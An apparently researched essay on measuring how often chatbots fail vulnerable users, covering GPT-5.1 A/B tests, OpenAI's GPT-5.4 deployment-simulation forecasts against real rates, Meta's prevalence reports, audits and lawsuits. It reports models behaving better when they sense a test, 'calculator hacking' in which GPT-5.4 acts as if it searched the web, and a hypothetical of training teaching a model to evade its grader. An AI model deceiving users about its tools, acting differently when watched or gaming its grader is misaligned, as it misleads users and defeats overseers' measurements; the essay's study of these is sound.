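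GPT-5.1 Instant would probably have failed a non-inferiority rule in all three areas, including mental health, where it appeared to have improved slightly. To pass, the whole range of plausible differences would have had to fall within the margin, and "low statistical confidence" means that this range was wide. Only the Thinking version's result for emotional reliance looks strong enough to pass. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to run a larger test or keep the October version.

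Schultzberg and colleagues show that if a new version has to pass guardrails in several areas, the developer doesn't need a stricter significance level for each one, because a bad version would have to pass by chance in the area where it ought to fail. But a good version could fail by chance in any area. With 80% power in each of three independent areas, it would pass all three only 51% of the time. Raising this to 80% requires about 93% power in each area, and therefore larger tests.

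The developer also has to choose the margin, and no statistical method can determine how much additional harm is acceptable in one release or over several.

### Is it right to expose more people?

Adding users to a test gives it more statistical power, but it also exposes more people to a model that may be worse, and some of them may be suicidal. Lindon and Malek raise the same concern about ordinary software. Users in a canary release suffer from its faults even if the software is never released more widely, so they want the test to end as soon as it detects a problem.

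The number of extra failures is fairly small, though. In a test large enough to detect a 25% rise in mental health failures, the new version would produce about 71 more bad replies than the old one. If the developer released it to everyone, at 18 billion messages a week, it would produce about 160,000 extra bad replies every week. These figures apply the Thinking model's rate to all of ChatGPT, so they only illustrate the scale. Even so, a developer that plans to launch within days can't easily justify a small test as a way to protect the people in it, since nearly all users will soon get the new version anyway.

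The argument is stronger when the developer could learn the same thing without exposing anyone, for example by having the new model answer old conversations. It is also stronger when nobody urgently needs the new version. GPT-5.1's main attractions were its tone and its ability to follow instructions, and people who were happy with the October version would have lost little by waiting a few weeks.

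A test can be unfair to those who take part even if it causes little total harm. People in a drug trial agree to the risk, and doctors monitor them for side effects. ChatGPT users in an A/B test may not know they are in one. Users in crisis also bear nearly all the risk, while everyone benefits from the result.

A staged rollout can reduce this risk. The developer first releases the model to enough users to detect a fourfold increase in failures, which takes about 124,000 turns for mental health. It expands to 672,000 turns, enough to detect a doubling, only if the first results are acceptable. By the time the new version has produced millions of turns, the developer has probably ruled out the worst outcomes. With a sequential test, the developer can stop any stage early.

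The developer can also send the riskiest conversations to a safer model during the test, as OpenAI already did with some conversations in ordinary use. This protects the most vulnerable users but removes many of the failures the test is meant to count. The new version could then look safer than it is, unless the same routing stays in place after launch, in which case the test measures what users will experience.

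### Measuring after launch

OpenAI continued its measurements after the release to get more precise rates and decide whether it needed further safeguards, such as more routing. After a release, exposure is no longer limited to a small group, and it is harder to compare the old and new models fairly. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 to paying users first and to everyone else over the following days. It kept GPT-5 available for three months, but only to paying users who chose it. In both cases, the people using the old model differed systematically from those using the new one. Keeping a randomly chosen 1% of users on the October version for a few weeks would have preserved a fair comparison.

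The only published check on the November A/B results covers the Thinking version. The A/B test had suggested, with low confidence, that this version gave fewer bad replies about self-harm. Williams and colleagues found that the rate hardly changed in real use. But each of their samples contained only about 11 failures, so they could have reliably detected an increase only if the rate had risen to about 2.6 times its old level.

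For Instant, the version that most people used, OpenAI seems to have published no such rates. It replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, after four weeks. In March 2026, OpenAI reported results from its new tests with simulated users, in which GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.832 on mental health and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 1.000. OpenAI didn't include the October version of GPT-5, so the results can't show whether the November release had made ChatGPT worse.

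## GPT-5.4: a forecast of failure rates checked against real use

Before it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had only the results of difficult test conversations and small A/B tests. When it released GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026, it published a forecast of how often the model would fail in ordinary use. In June it published a comparison of the forecast with the rates it had since measured. Most of the forecasts were roughly right, but OpenAI had expected failures involving emotional reliance to become slightly less common, and they became two and a half times as common.

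### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The forecast came from a deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues describe in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, in this case GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
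4. Fix the grader's instructions for every kind of failure and grade the replies. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user tells GPT-5.2 across 20 messages that ChatGPT understands him better than his wife does, then asks whether he should stop confiding in her. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 receives the whole conversation and answers the last question, but the user never sees this answer. A grader then decides whether it encourages harmful dependency.

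Because the sample contains recipes and essays in their usual proportions, the share of failing replies is a direct estimate of the production rate.

Replaying real conversations also makes the model less likely to notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and 99–100% of those from traditional tests. These traditional tests covered scheming, cheating, coding and maths, so the result doesn't show whether models recognise OpenAI's mental health tests.

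### What the rates include

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of failure, 11 for disallowed content and 9 for misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools.

Three of the categories directly concern vulnerable users: emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. The mental health category covers responses that reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and the self-harm category covers unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide.

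The sample includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI employees, the company's coding tool Codex, and apps that other companies build on its models. People who are ashamed of suicidal thoughts may prefer a Temporary Chat, so the sample could miss some of the most relevant conversations.

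In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI explained that its forecast ignored safeguards outside the model, such as systems that block a reply, and that it therefore expected the real rates to be lower. The real rates do seem to include the effect of these safeguards. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post to the study, that they measured production rates with the full set of safeguards in place. If so, the safeguards can't explain why a real rate was higher than the forecast.

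### The evidence at release

OpenAI had two sets of results on GPT-5.4 before the launch, and both favoured the new model. The table compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4:

| | Failing replies in conversations with simulated users | Forecast failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 4.7% → 1.5% | 16.2 → 9.6 |
| Mental health | 2.5% → 1.5% | 5.4 → 2.7 |
| Self-harm | 4.5% → 2.3% | 3.6 → 2.7 |

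OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 did better than previous models on all of its simulated mental health conversations. The company treated the forecast as another sign that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in bad behaviour.

Williams and colleagues didn't use this forecast for their main analysis. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real rates. These predictions came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

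The blinding also meant that the research team didn't learn the real rates until almost seven weeks after the launch. That delay is reasonable for a scientific test of the method, but a developer using production rates to decide on a rollback would have to look much sooner. It is unclear from the study whether other staff at OpenAI were doing so.

### Better on direction than on the rate itself

The simulation did well at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while the challenging-prompt tests did so seven times.

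Three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test couldn't predict a direction. Across all 13 cases, the simulation was right and the prompts wrong five times, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The simulation's advantage is probably real, but 13 cases is a small sample.

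The summary of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives only one result, that the predictions were correct "92 percent of the time". That figure excludes the smaller changes. With them included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%), compared with 16 of 27 for the challenging prompts.

None of the 13 cases concerned self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The self-harm rate never changed by as much as half, and the researchers left the other two categories out of this comparison because they had no comparable challenging-prompt results for them. Across all categories with large changes, including mental health and emotional reliance, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time.

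A correct direction can also hide a large error. These are the self-harm results for three releases, per 100,000 turns:

| Model | Forecast | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The GPT-5.2 forecast counts as a success because the rate did fall, from 5.5 to 5.0. But the simulation predicted a rate of 1.3, about a quarter of the actual one. Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was blind, since Williams and colleagues produced the other two after the fact.

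A release decision may depend on the failure rate itself. For predicting that rate, the assumption that the new model would fail exactly as often as the old one was a strong baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. The simulation didn't significantly outperform the baseline in the forecast from before the release, the revised forecast, or a final version in which the researchers had corrected errors in the inputs.

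This is partly because many rates barely changed, which makes the assumption of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but in only three of the other nine. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. At that error, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 could mean a real rate of about 7 or 15, and half of the forecasts were further off. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge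 that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method for now.

### Emotional reliance went the other way

For each of the three categories closest to user wellbeing, assuming no change in the failure rate would have been more accurate than the simulation. The table gives failures per 100,000 turns. The 95% ranges in brackets assume samples of 200,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, which are the numbers of conversations in the study.

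| | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use | GPT-5.4 rate as a multiple of GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 (8.1–18.5) | 10.6 | 32.1 (28.1–36.6) | 2.5 (1.7–3.9) |
| Mental health | 3.5 (1.4–7.2) | 3.1 | 5.2 (3.6–7.1) | 1.5 (0.7–3.3) |
| Self-harm | 5.1 (2.4–9.2) | 5.5 | 3.7 (2.4–5.4) | 0.7 (0.4–1.5) |

The rise in emotional reliance almost certainly isn't due to chance, though the changes in mental health and self-harm could be. GPT-5.2 encouraged harmful dependency in about one reply in 7,900, compared with about one in 3,100 for GPT-5.4. In 100 million turns, that would be 32,100 failures instead of 12,600. Any rule applied to the forecast would have been based on a predicted small improvement.

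The sample sizes are approximate. Williams and colleagues also list 200,000 conversations for the original GPT-5 but report an extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 turns, which would be 0.2 failures in 200,000 turns. That sample must have had more turns, perhaps because it included several from some conversations. If the GPT-5.2 sample was larger too, the evidence for a rise in emotional reliance is even stronger. The rise in mental health failures could be chance even with 700,000 turns for each model.

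The ranges also assume that failures are independent. If failures came in groups of four, emotional reliance would still have risen by a factor of between 1.1 and 5.8.

The baseline is less certain. In the system card, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 an emotional reliance failure rate of 16.2 per 100,000, not 12.6. It doesn't explain the difference, although it warns that its traffic and grading systems change over time. Failures still doubled from the higher baseline. For mental health, whether failures increased at all depends on the baseline, because the card lists GPT-5.2 at 5.4, slightly above GPT-5.4's real rate of 5.2.

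### Why the forecast was wrong

Chance can't explain the gap between the forecast of 10.6 and the real rate of 32.1. Even if the forecast came from only 100,000 simulated replies, its plausible range would extend to about 20, well below 28, the lowest plausible real rate.

The grader probably doesn't explain this gap either. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies with fixed instructions, and GPT-5.4 wrote both. If the grader misclassified GPT-5.4's tone as encouraging dependency, it would have done so in the simulation too. But this argument doesn't apply to the comparison with GPT-5.2, whose tone may have been different.

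The two main remaining explanations are that the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which GPT-5.4 really runs, or that people's conversations with GPT-5.4 differed from those with GPT-5.2. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also replayed real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had it write the last reply again. Any difference between these replies and the real ones must come from the replay or from chance, because the model and the conversations are the same.

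They found that the replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, but the emotional reliance forecast was off by a factor of 3. Changes in the conversations can therefore explain most, but not all, of that error, and the replay must have made the forecast too low by a factor of at least 1.2.

The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the one that serves real users, which they have since corrected. Web searches are also hard to replay because the results change, but this probably matters more for calculator hacking than for emotional reliance. Missing details about the user could matter more for emotional reliance. If the replay left out some of what ChatGPT remembers about a person, its replies might be less intimate than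 the real ones, though the study doesn't test this.

The conversations may have changed between the two samples. The GPT-5.2 sample ends on 31 January and the GPT-5.4 sample covers 12 to 26 March. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and some users who were attached to it may have moved to the Thinking models. In that case, some of the rise would come from a change in who was using the model.

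GPT-5.4 itself may also have changed the conversations. Suppose a lonely user talks to ChatGPT every evening, and GPT-5.2 has suggested in several of its 39 replies that he call his sister. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 writes only the fortieth reply and may continue that pattern. In real use, GPT-5.4 writes all forty replies, so if it is a little more possessive from the start, the user may become more attached and later replies may become worse.

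Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it concerns the forecasts in general. An effect that builds up over weeks could still matter for emotional reliance, where the failure is a relationship between the user and the chatbot.

The rise could also be ordinary fluctuation, especially since the GPT-5.4 sample covers only two weeks. Rates often vary from week to week under one model, but the largest changes tended to come between models, so fluctuation alone is a less likely explanation for a rise this big.

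OpenAI could narrow down the cause by having GPT-5.2 answer the March conversations. If GPT-5.2 failed about as often as GPT-5.4, the conversations would be the more likely cause. If GPT-5.2 stayed near its old failure rate, the more likely cause would be the change of model. Only an A/B test lasting several weeks could also show whether GPT-5.4 made users more attached over time.

### OpenAI's response

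OpenAI appears not to have publicly explained the rise in emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues list the three figures in an appendix but discuss calculator hacking as the main error. The June announcement and The Decoder's article don't mention emotional reliance.

OpenAI came closest to responding in the GPT-5.5 system card of 23 April, two days after the researchers first looked at the real rates. It called the simulation "still experimental" and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases, citing differences between GPT-5.4's real and replayed replies. OpenAI didn't single out emotional reliance, and it again used the simulation to forecast disallowed content, this time for GPT-5.5.

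In June, OpenAI said it had already used insights from deployment simulation in its decisions about mitigations and deployment, but gave no example. It described the challenging-prompt tests as its current baseline for launch decisions. It also acknowledged that the simulation's occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a large predicted increase is real. The emotional reliance forecast shows that the method can also miss a real increase.

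### Failures nobody is looking for

Forecasting how often a known kind of misbehaviour occurs requires a grader that can detect it. To find new kinds, Williams and colleagues ran an automated search, which could reliably find only those that occur in at least 2.86 of every 100,000 turns.

At this rate, a new kind of failure would appear 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000, and the chance of it appearing fewer than the required ten times is 0.5%. With up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

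The limit is low for a search of this kind but high for mental health failures. ChatGPT receives 18 billion messages a week, so with one reply to each, a failure just below the limit could occur about half a million times a week and the search might still miss it. GPT-5.2's mental health failures, at 3.5 per 100,000, were only slightly above the limit, and that category combines delusions, mania and paranoia. A new failure that affects people with only one of these conditions could easily fall below the limit.

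The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but it looked only for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and not for new ways of harming vulnerable users. There is also little evidence that the search works. Applied to old data, it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in that period.

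Known failures don't have to be common enough for the search to discover them, but according to OpenAI's announcement, the simulation can't be expected to measure a behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. A failure at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000, which is enough to show that it exists but not to tell whether a new model has doubled the rate.

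### Could outsiders run the same test?

Nearly all the evidence in this case comes from OpenAI's private logs and its own graders. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could replace the logs with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had newer models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

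The predictions from WildChat were less accurate than those from OpenAI's own data, but better than the age of the conversations would suggest. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. In 64% of cases, the WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models failed more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models in their own analysis, found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11.

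Such estimates would be of little use to an outsider applying a limit of 5 failures per 100,000 conversations. The sample is also small for measuring rare failures. At GPT-5.2's real rates, 100,000 conversations would contain three or four mental health failures and about 13 emotional reliance failures. At GPT-5.4's rate, there would be about 32 emotional reliance failures, an increase that an outsider could detect if WildChat users wrote about the same things as today's users.

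The sampled conversations probably underrepresent dependence, delusions and crises. About two thirds contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, while dependence and delusions tend to develop over much longer exchanges. People who know their chats will be published may also avoid writing about a crisis.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read to judge whether the model is deceptive. The graders don't need that reasoning for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, so outsiders can assess these categories more easily.

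Companies can't share their users' chats with one another, but public conversations also make it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged whether each answer was misaligned in any way. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic. But at GPT-5.2's rate of mental health failures, only about three in ten tests of this size would include even one, so the ranking contains almost no information about how safe the models are for people in a crisis.

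## Developers who measure their own harm rates: the precedent of Meta

In every case so far, OpenAI wrote the policies, built the graders and decided which results to publish. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has done much the same since May 2018, when it began to report how much of what people see on its platforms breaks its rules. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who asked for regular mental health reports, named Meta's reports as one of his models. An accounting firm has audited Meta's reports, a former employee has criticised them before the US Senate, and 33 states have accused Meta of using them to mislead the public.

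### What Meta counts

Meta's main measure is *prevalence*, the share of content views that show something its rules forbid. Unlike exposure prevalence, it counts views rather than people. The company, then called Facebook, chose to count views instead of posts because a post can hurt more people when more people see it (Facebook, 2019). It later described prevalence as "the most important metric" (Facebook, 2021).

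To estimate the share of views that contain forbidden content, Meta samples views and has reviewers label the posts. If two reviewers disagree, a third decides. Meta samples more heavily where it expects violations, and it publishes a 95% range or, for rare violations, only an upper limit. In the last quarter of 2021, forbidden content about suicide and self-injury made up at most 0.05% of views on each platform, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022).

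Meta acknowledges that this method treats harm as proportional to views. The tenth self-harm post a vulnerable girl sees in an evening counts as much as one that an adult scrolls past. The figures also leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram.

### What the auditors checked

In May 2022, the accounting firm EY gave a clean opinion on Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. Its auditors inspected documents, recalculated metrics and questioned staff, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* by Sarang, a manager at Meta. Sarang wrote that EY had full access to the necessary data and that "no company should grade its own homework".

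EY concluded that Meta had suitable internal controls and had calculated the metrics according to its own stated criteria. It explicitly gave no assurance about Meta's rules or how Meta identified and labelled violations. EY could have given the same opinion even if reviewers had passed thousands of cruel posts as harmless banter, which would have made the prevalence figure too low. EY also warned that "different but acceptable measurement techniques" can give materially different results.

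A similar audit of OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning would check whether staff had sampled the conversations properly and calculated the rate correctly. It wouldn't establish whether the classifier's specificity was 99.95% or 99.85%. In the earlier example, this difference determined whether the estimate represented a million people or none.

### What teenagers reported

Meta also asked users directly what had happened to them in the past seven days, in one of its internal surveys, Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). The Record gives the number of users surveyed as "238,00", presumably a misprint for 238,000.

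Arturo Bejar, who had led Facebook's user safety work until 2015, returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019 and sent Meta's leaders some of the survey results in October 2021. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, gave the Senate the figures for users aged 13 to 15:

| | Teenagers reporting it in the past week | Meta's published prevalence on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying | 21.8% were a target | 0.05–0.06% of views |
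| Unwanted sexual advances | 13% received them | None |
| Feeling worse after comparing themselves with others | 39.4% | None |

The bullying prevalence comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021), published the month after Bejar's email. The survey share is about 400 times that prevalence.

The survey figures are also uncertain. Researchers at Meta first put the rate of unwanted sexual advances at 24.4% and later revised it to 13%, and Bejar doesn't explain the revision in his testimony. Respondents may also interpret the questions differently or misremember when something happened.

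### Why both figures can be correct

Suppose a teenager sees 450 posts a week, and 0.055% of views show bullying that breaks the platform's rules. If these views are spread evenly, the teenager has a 22% chance of seeing at least one such post in a week. For someone who sees 1,000 posts, the chance is 42%. A tiny share of views can therefore affect a large share of people. The 22% figure is close to the survey's 21.8% by coincidence, because the survey asked who had been a target, and most people who see a bullying post aren't its target.

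The two figures also cover different events. Many sexual advances presumably arrive in private messages, which Meta doesn't sample, and much of what hurts teenagers doesn't break any rule. Bejar reported that during his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems users flagged didn't violate company policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. Meta said it is hard to distinguish bullying from a joke without knowing the people involved.

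Chatbot failure rates have the same limitation. If ChatGPT agrees every evening that a user's friends don't understand him, each reply might pass the grader even as he gradually stops seeing them.

Counting complaints would be an even worse way to measure harm. Bejar told Meta's leaders that 51% of Instagram users said they had a negative experience in a weekly survey, that 1% of those users reported the content, and that 2% of those who reported it got it removed. At those rates, out of a million users, 510,000 would have had a bad experience, 5,100 would have reported it and 102 would have got the content removed.

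### Meta's reply and the trials

The states' complaint also cited another internal survey, TRIPS. In May 2020, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination, according to Business Insider's *Meta 'misled' the public* (2023). A few months later, Meta reported that hate speech made up 0.10–0.11% of views. The states argued that publishing only the low figure created a false impression that harmful content was rare.

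Meta replied that the surveys don't measure prevalence, that it uses them to develop features such as warnings about hurtful comments, and that the states had relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". After Bejar's testimony, its spokeswoman pointed to more than 30 tools to support teenagers (Michigan Public, 2023). Meta is right that the surveys don't measure prevalence, but that doesn't answer the states' complaint, because a correctly calculated prevalence figure can still mislead if people take it for the share of users who come to harm.

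In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and the effects on children's mental health. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million (WXXI News, *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, 2026), and Meta said it would appeal. As reported, the verdict is about what Meta told the public and includes no finding that Meta had miscalculated prevalence. Another New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, on subjects including hate speech and misinformation (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*).

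In a case about attributable harm, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google to blame for one woman's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Neither prevalence nor the surveys could have settled her case, because both describe populations rather than the cause of one person's illness.

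A coalition of states took Meta to trial in California in August, and Bejar testified on the first day, according to The Irish Times' *Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram* (2026).

### How a harm rate can fall without less harm

*Goodhart's law* holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. According to Bejar, once Meta adopts a metric, employees have concrete incentives to move it, and the metric helps determine how many people work in a department. A blocking threshold would strengthen those incentives, since a bad figure could delay a product.

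Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 bad replies in 10 million turns and the grader catches 800 of them, so the developer reports 8 failures per 100,000 turns. False alarms are left out for simplicity. Each of the following changes would lower the reported rate by a quarter:

| Change | Bad replies by the old standard | Counted | Turns | Reported rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 10 million | 8 |
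| A new policy permits a quarter of the replies that the old one banned | 1,000 | 600 | 10 million | 6 |
| Users disguise a quarter of the conversations with bad replies, and the grader misses these | 1,000 | 600 | 10 million | 6 |
| A quarter of the users at risk move to an equally bad chatbot | 750 here, 250 elsewhere | 600 | 10 million | 6 |
| Harmless use grows until there are a third more turns | 1,000 | 800 | 13.3 million | 6 |

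None of these requires bad faith. A company may have good reasons to change its policy. In January 2025, Meta announced steps "to allow for more speech", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Posts that such a change permits no longer count as violations, even if they still hurt someone. Users may also learn that ChatGPT answers an open mention of suicide with a hotline number, and present their plans as a short story instead. Transluce found that newer models still sometimes handle this format badly.

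The case in the last row is probably the most common, because it happens whenever a chatbot becomes popular for coding. Publishing the number of failures alongside the rate would reveal it. Publishing failures per sensitive turn would be even better, as long as the developer doesn't change what counts as sensitive.

### When the model learns what the grader misses

Training can lower the grader's sensitivity without any change to the grader. Suppose it catches every reply that openly agrees with a delusion, but only one in three that encourage it more subtly. The developer then uses the grader's scores as a reward in training:

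| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies that openly agree | 700 | 150 |
| Bad replies that encourage subtly | 300 | 750 |
| All bad replies | 1,000 | 900 |
| Caught by the grader | 800 | 400 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 80% | 44% |
| Reported rate per 100,000 turns | 8 | 4 |

The reported rate halves, while bad replies fall by only 10%. If the developer corrects for missed cases with the old sensitivity of 80%, it will estimate 500 bad replies when there are actually 900. The correction works only if somebody remeasures the sensitivity on the new model.

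These numbers are invented, and no published evidence shows that this has happened with a mental health grader. In October 2025, OpenAI found larger improvements when automated graders scored the responses than when clinicians did. This is what one would expect if the problem had occurred, but the two comparisons also used different older models, which could explain the difference.

Meta may be heading for a similar problem. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. The next one, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%, down from 0.10–0.11%. Meta credited the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but it didn't say whether related models had also helped measure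 it. If the same model removes posts and labels the sample used to measure prevalence, any forbidden post it doesn't recognise stays online and goes uncounted. In the extreme case, a model that recognises 800 of 1,000 forbidden posts would remove those 800 and miss the other 200 again when labelling the sample, so the measured prevalence would be zero.

### Frozen graders and fresh labels

A developer can freeze the grader, using the same model and instructions for every version it compares, so that changes in labelling don't look like changes in harm. Meta has had this problem with human reviewers. Between two quarters of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better reviewer training and workflows. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for an increase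 in violent content on Facebook.

Meta deserves some credit for disclosing this. But under a release rule with a margin of 25%, the Instagram increase would have counted as a serious regression, so such a rule would give a company a reason not to train its reviewers better. Having the newly trained reviewers relabel the old sample would remove that incentive.

Freezing the grader does not solve the problem in the training example, where the grader never changed. The developer would also have to keep the grader out of training. Even that may not be enough if staff use the grader's scores to choose among dozens of candidate models, because they may pick the one whose score benefits most from the grader's mistakes.

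Clinicians' labels can reveal the drop in sensitivity if the developer never trains on them. Finding the missed replies by random sampling would be impractical, since after training there are only 500 in 10 million turns, or one in 20,000. But suppose a broad filter, applied only to users' messages, selects 100,000 turns that contain 90% of the bad replies, and clinicians read 5,000 of these turns. They would find about 40 bad replies, of which the grader would have caught about 18. The estimated sensitivity would be about 44%, give or take 15 points, which is clearly below 80%.

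The clinicians would need to label new conversations for each release, because staff who consult the same set repeatedly end up optimizing for it. The developer should also publish how often the clinicians disagree.

### Audits and access for outsiders

A chatbot audit would need to cover the part that EY left out. The auditors could draw their own sample of conversations, have their own clinicians label it and publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model version. They would need access to private conversations. Bejar rejects the argument that privacy rules this out. He says Facebook regularly brought in outside experts who were bound by the same privacy and security standards as the company.

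As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent audit of the graders that OpenAI or Anthropic use for mental health. Nelson and colleagues tested only a public OpenAI moderation tool, and Transluce tested models' replies rather than the graders.

Courts can also impose supervision. In August 2026, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, report that Biedscheid compared the harm to factory pollution because it spreads to families, schools and hospitals. A metric based on views on the platform doesn't capture this wider harm.

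The state had asked for an independent monitor. The order requires Meta to report in writing on its compliance twice a year for five years, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) quotes a children's advocate who welcomed the prospect of a court "checking the homework of these companies". The reported measures change the product, for example by limiting users under 18 to 90 hours a month, but none caps the rate of harm. Meta said it would appeal.

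### Surveys with a target

Bejar wants regulators to make companies survey teenagers regularly and publish the results every quarter. He also proposes penalties for companies where fewer than 90% of teenagers agree that they know what to do if something bad happens, that doing it helps, and that their actions make the community safer.

Surveys avoid several of the problems above because they don't depend on the company's policy to define harm or on a grader that the model could learn to fool. They are less suitable for measuring rare crises. If a chatbot developer surveyed 238,000 users, about 357 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%. At the 2% failure rate from the earlier worked example, about seven of them would have received a bad reply, which is far too few to compare two model versions.

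Bejar's target is about whether people get help, which he recommends measuring by asking them if they got what they needed. This works for a teenager who wants a bully to stop, but a user whose delusion ChatGPT had just confirmed would probably answer yes even though it had harmed them.

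## Withdrawing GPT-4o and other chatbots that users depended on

Holding back a release can leave users with an older model that gives them worse answers. Withdrawing a model also harms people who have built their work or emotional lives around it. *Replacement harm* is the harm to users when a model they depend on is withdrawn or changed, so it matters most for a threshold applied after launch.

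### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from 13 May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. After an outcry, OpenAI restored it within days, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Even subscribers didn't always get GPT-4o's answers, because OpenAI rerouted some sensitive conversations regardless of which model the user had selected.

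On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to OpenAI's help page, business and education customers could keep using the model in Custom GPTs, tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April.

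ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so 0.1% could be up to about 900,000 people. OpenAI didn't say which users it had counted, and the number would be smaller if it meant daily users. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share among those who could must have been higher. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The 0.1% figure is also higher than OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible psychosis or mania.

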